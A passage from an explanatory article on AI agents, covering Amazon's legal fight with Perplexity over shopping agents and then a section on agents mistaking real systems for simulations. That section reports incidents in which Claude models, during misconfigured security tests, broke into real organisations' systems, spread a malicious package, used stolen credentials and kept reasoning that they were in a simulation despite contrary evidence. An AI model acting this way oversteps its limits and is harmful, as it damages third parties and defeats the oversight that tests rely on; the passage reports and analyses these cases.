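Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed a revised complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That could matter a great deal, because Smith expressly left open whether different facts would show that Perplexity controls the assistant closely enough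 to be the one gaining access.

Amazon continues to block outside agents, including Meta's Muse. Other retailers are divided over how much to let agents do, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). A shop might therefore block an agent even if the agent's use of the shop wouldn't break the anti-hacking law.

### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

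An agent can also harm others besides the customer and the shop. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The models also lacked the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its released models.

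In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

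Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no single cause in their training. The tasks were cyberattacks, and there is no known link between these incidents and training in ALFWorld or WebShop.

The incidents show that an agent can cause real harm by treating real surroundings as simulated, so a test's safety shouldn't depend on the agent knowing whether its surroundings are real. Yao and colleagues' trial on Amazon and eBay didn't depend on that knowledge, because no order could go through whether or not the agent believed the shop was real.
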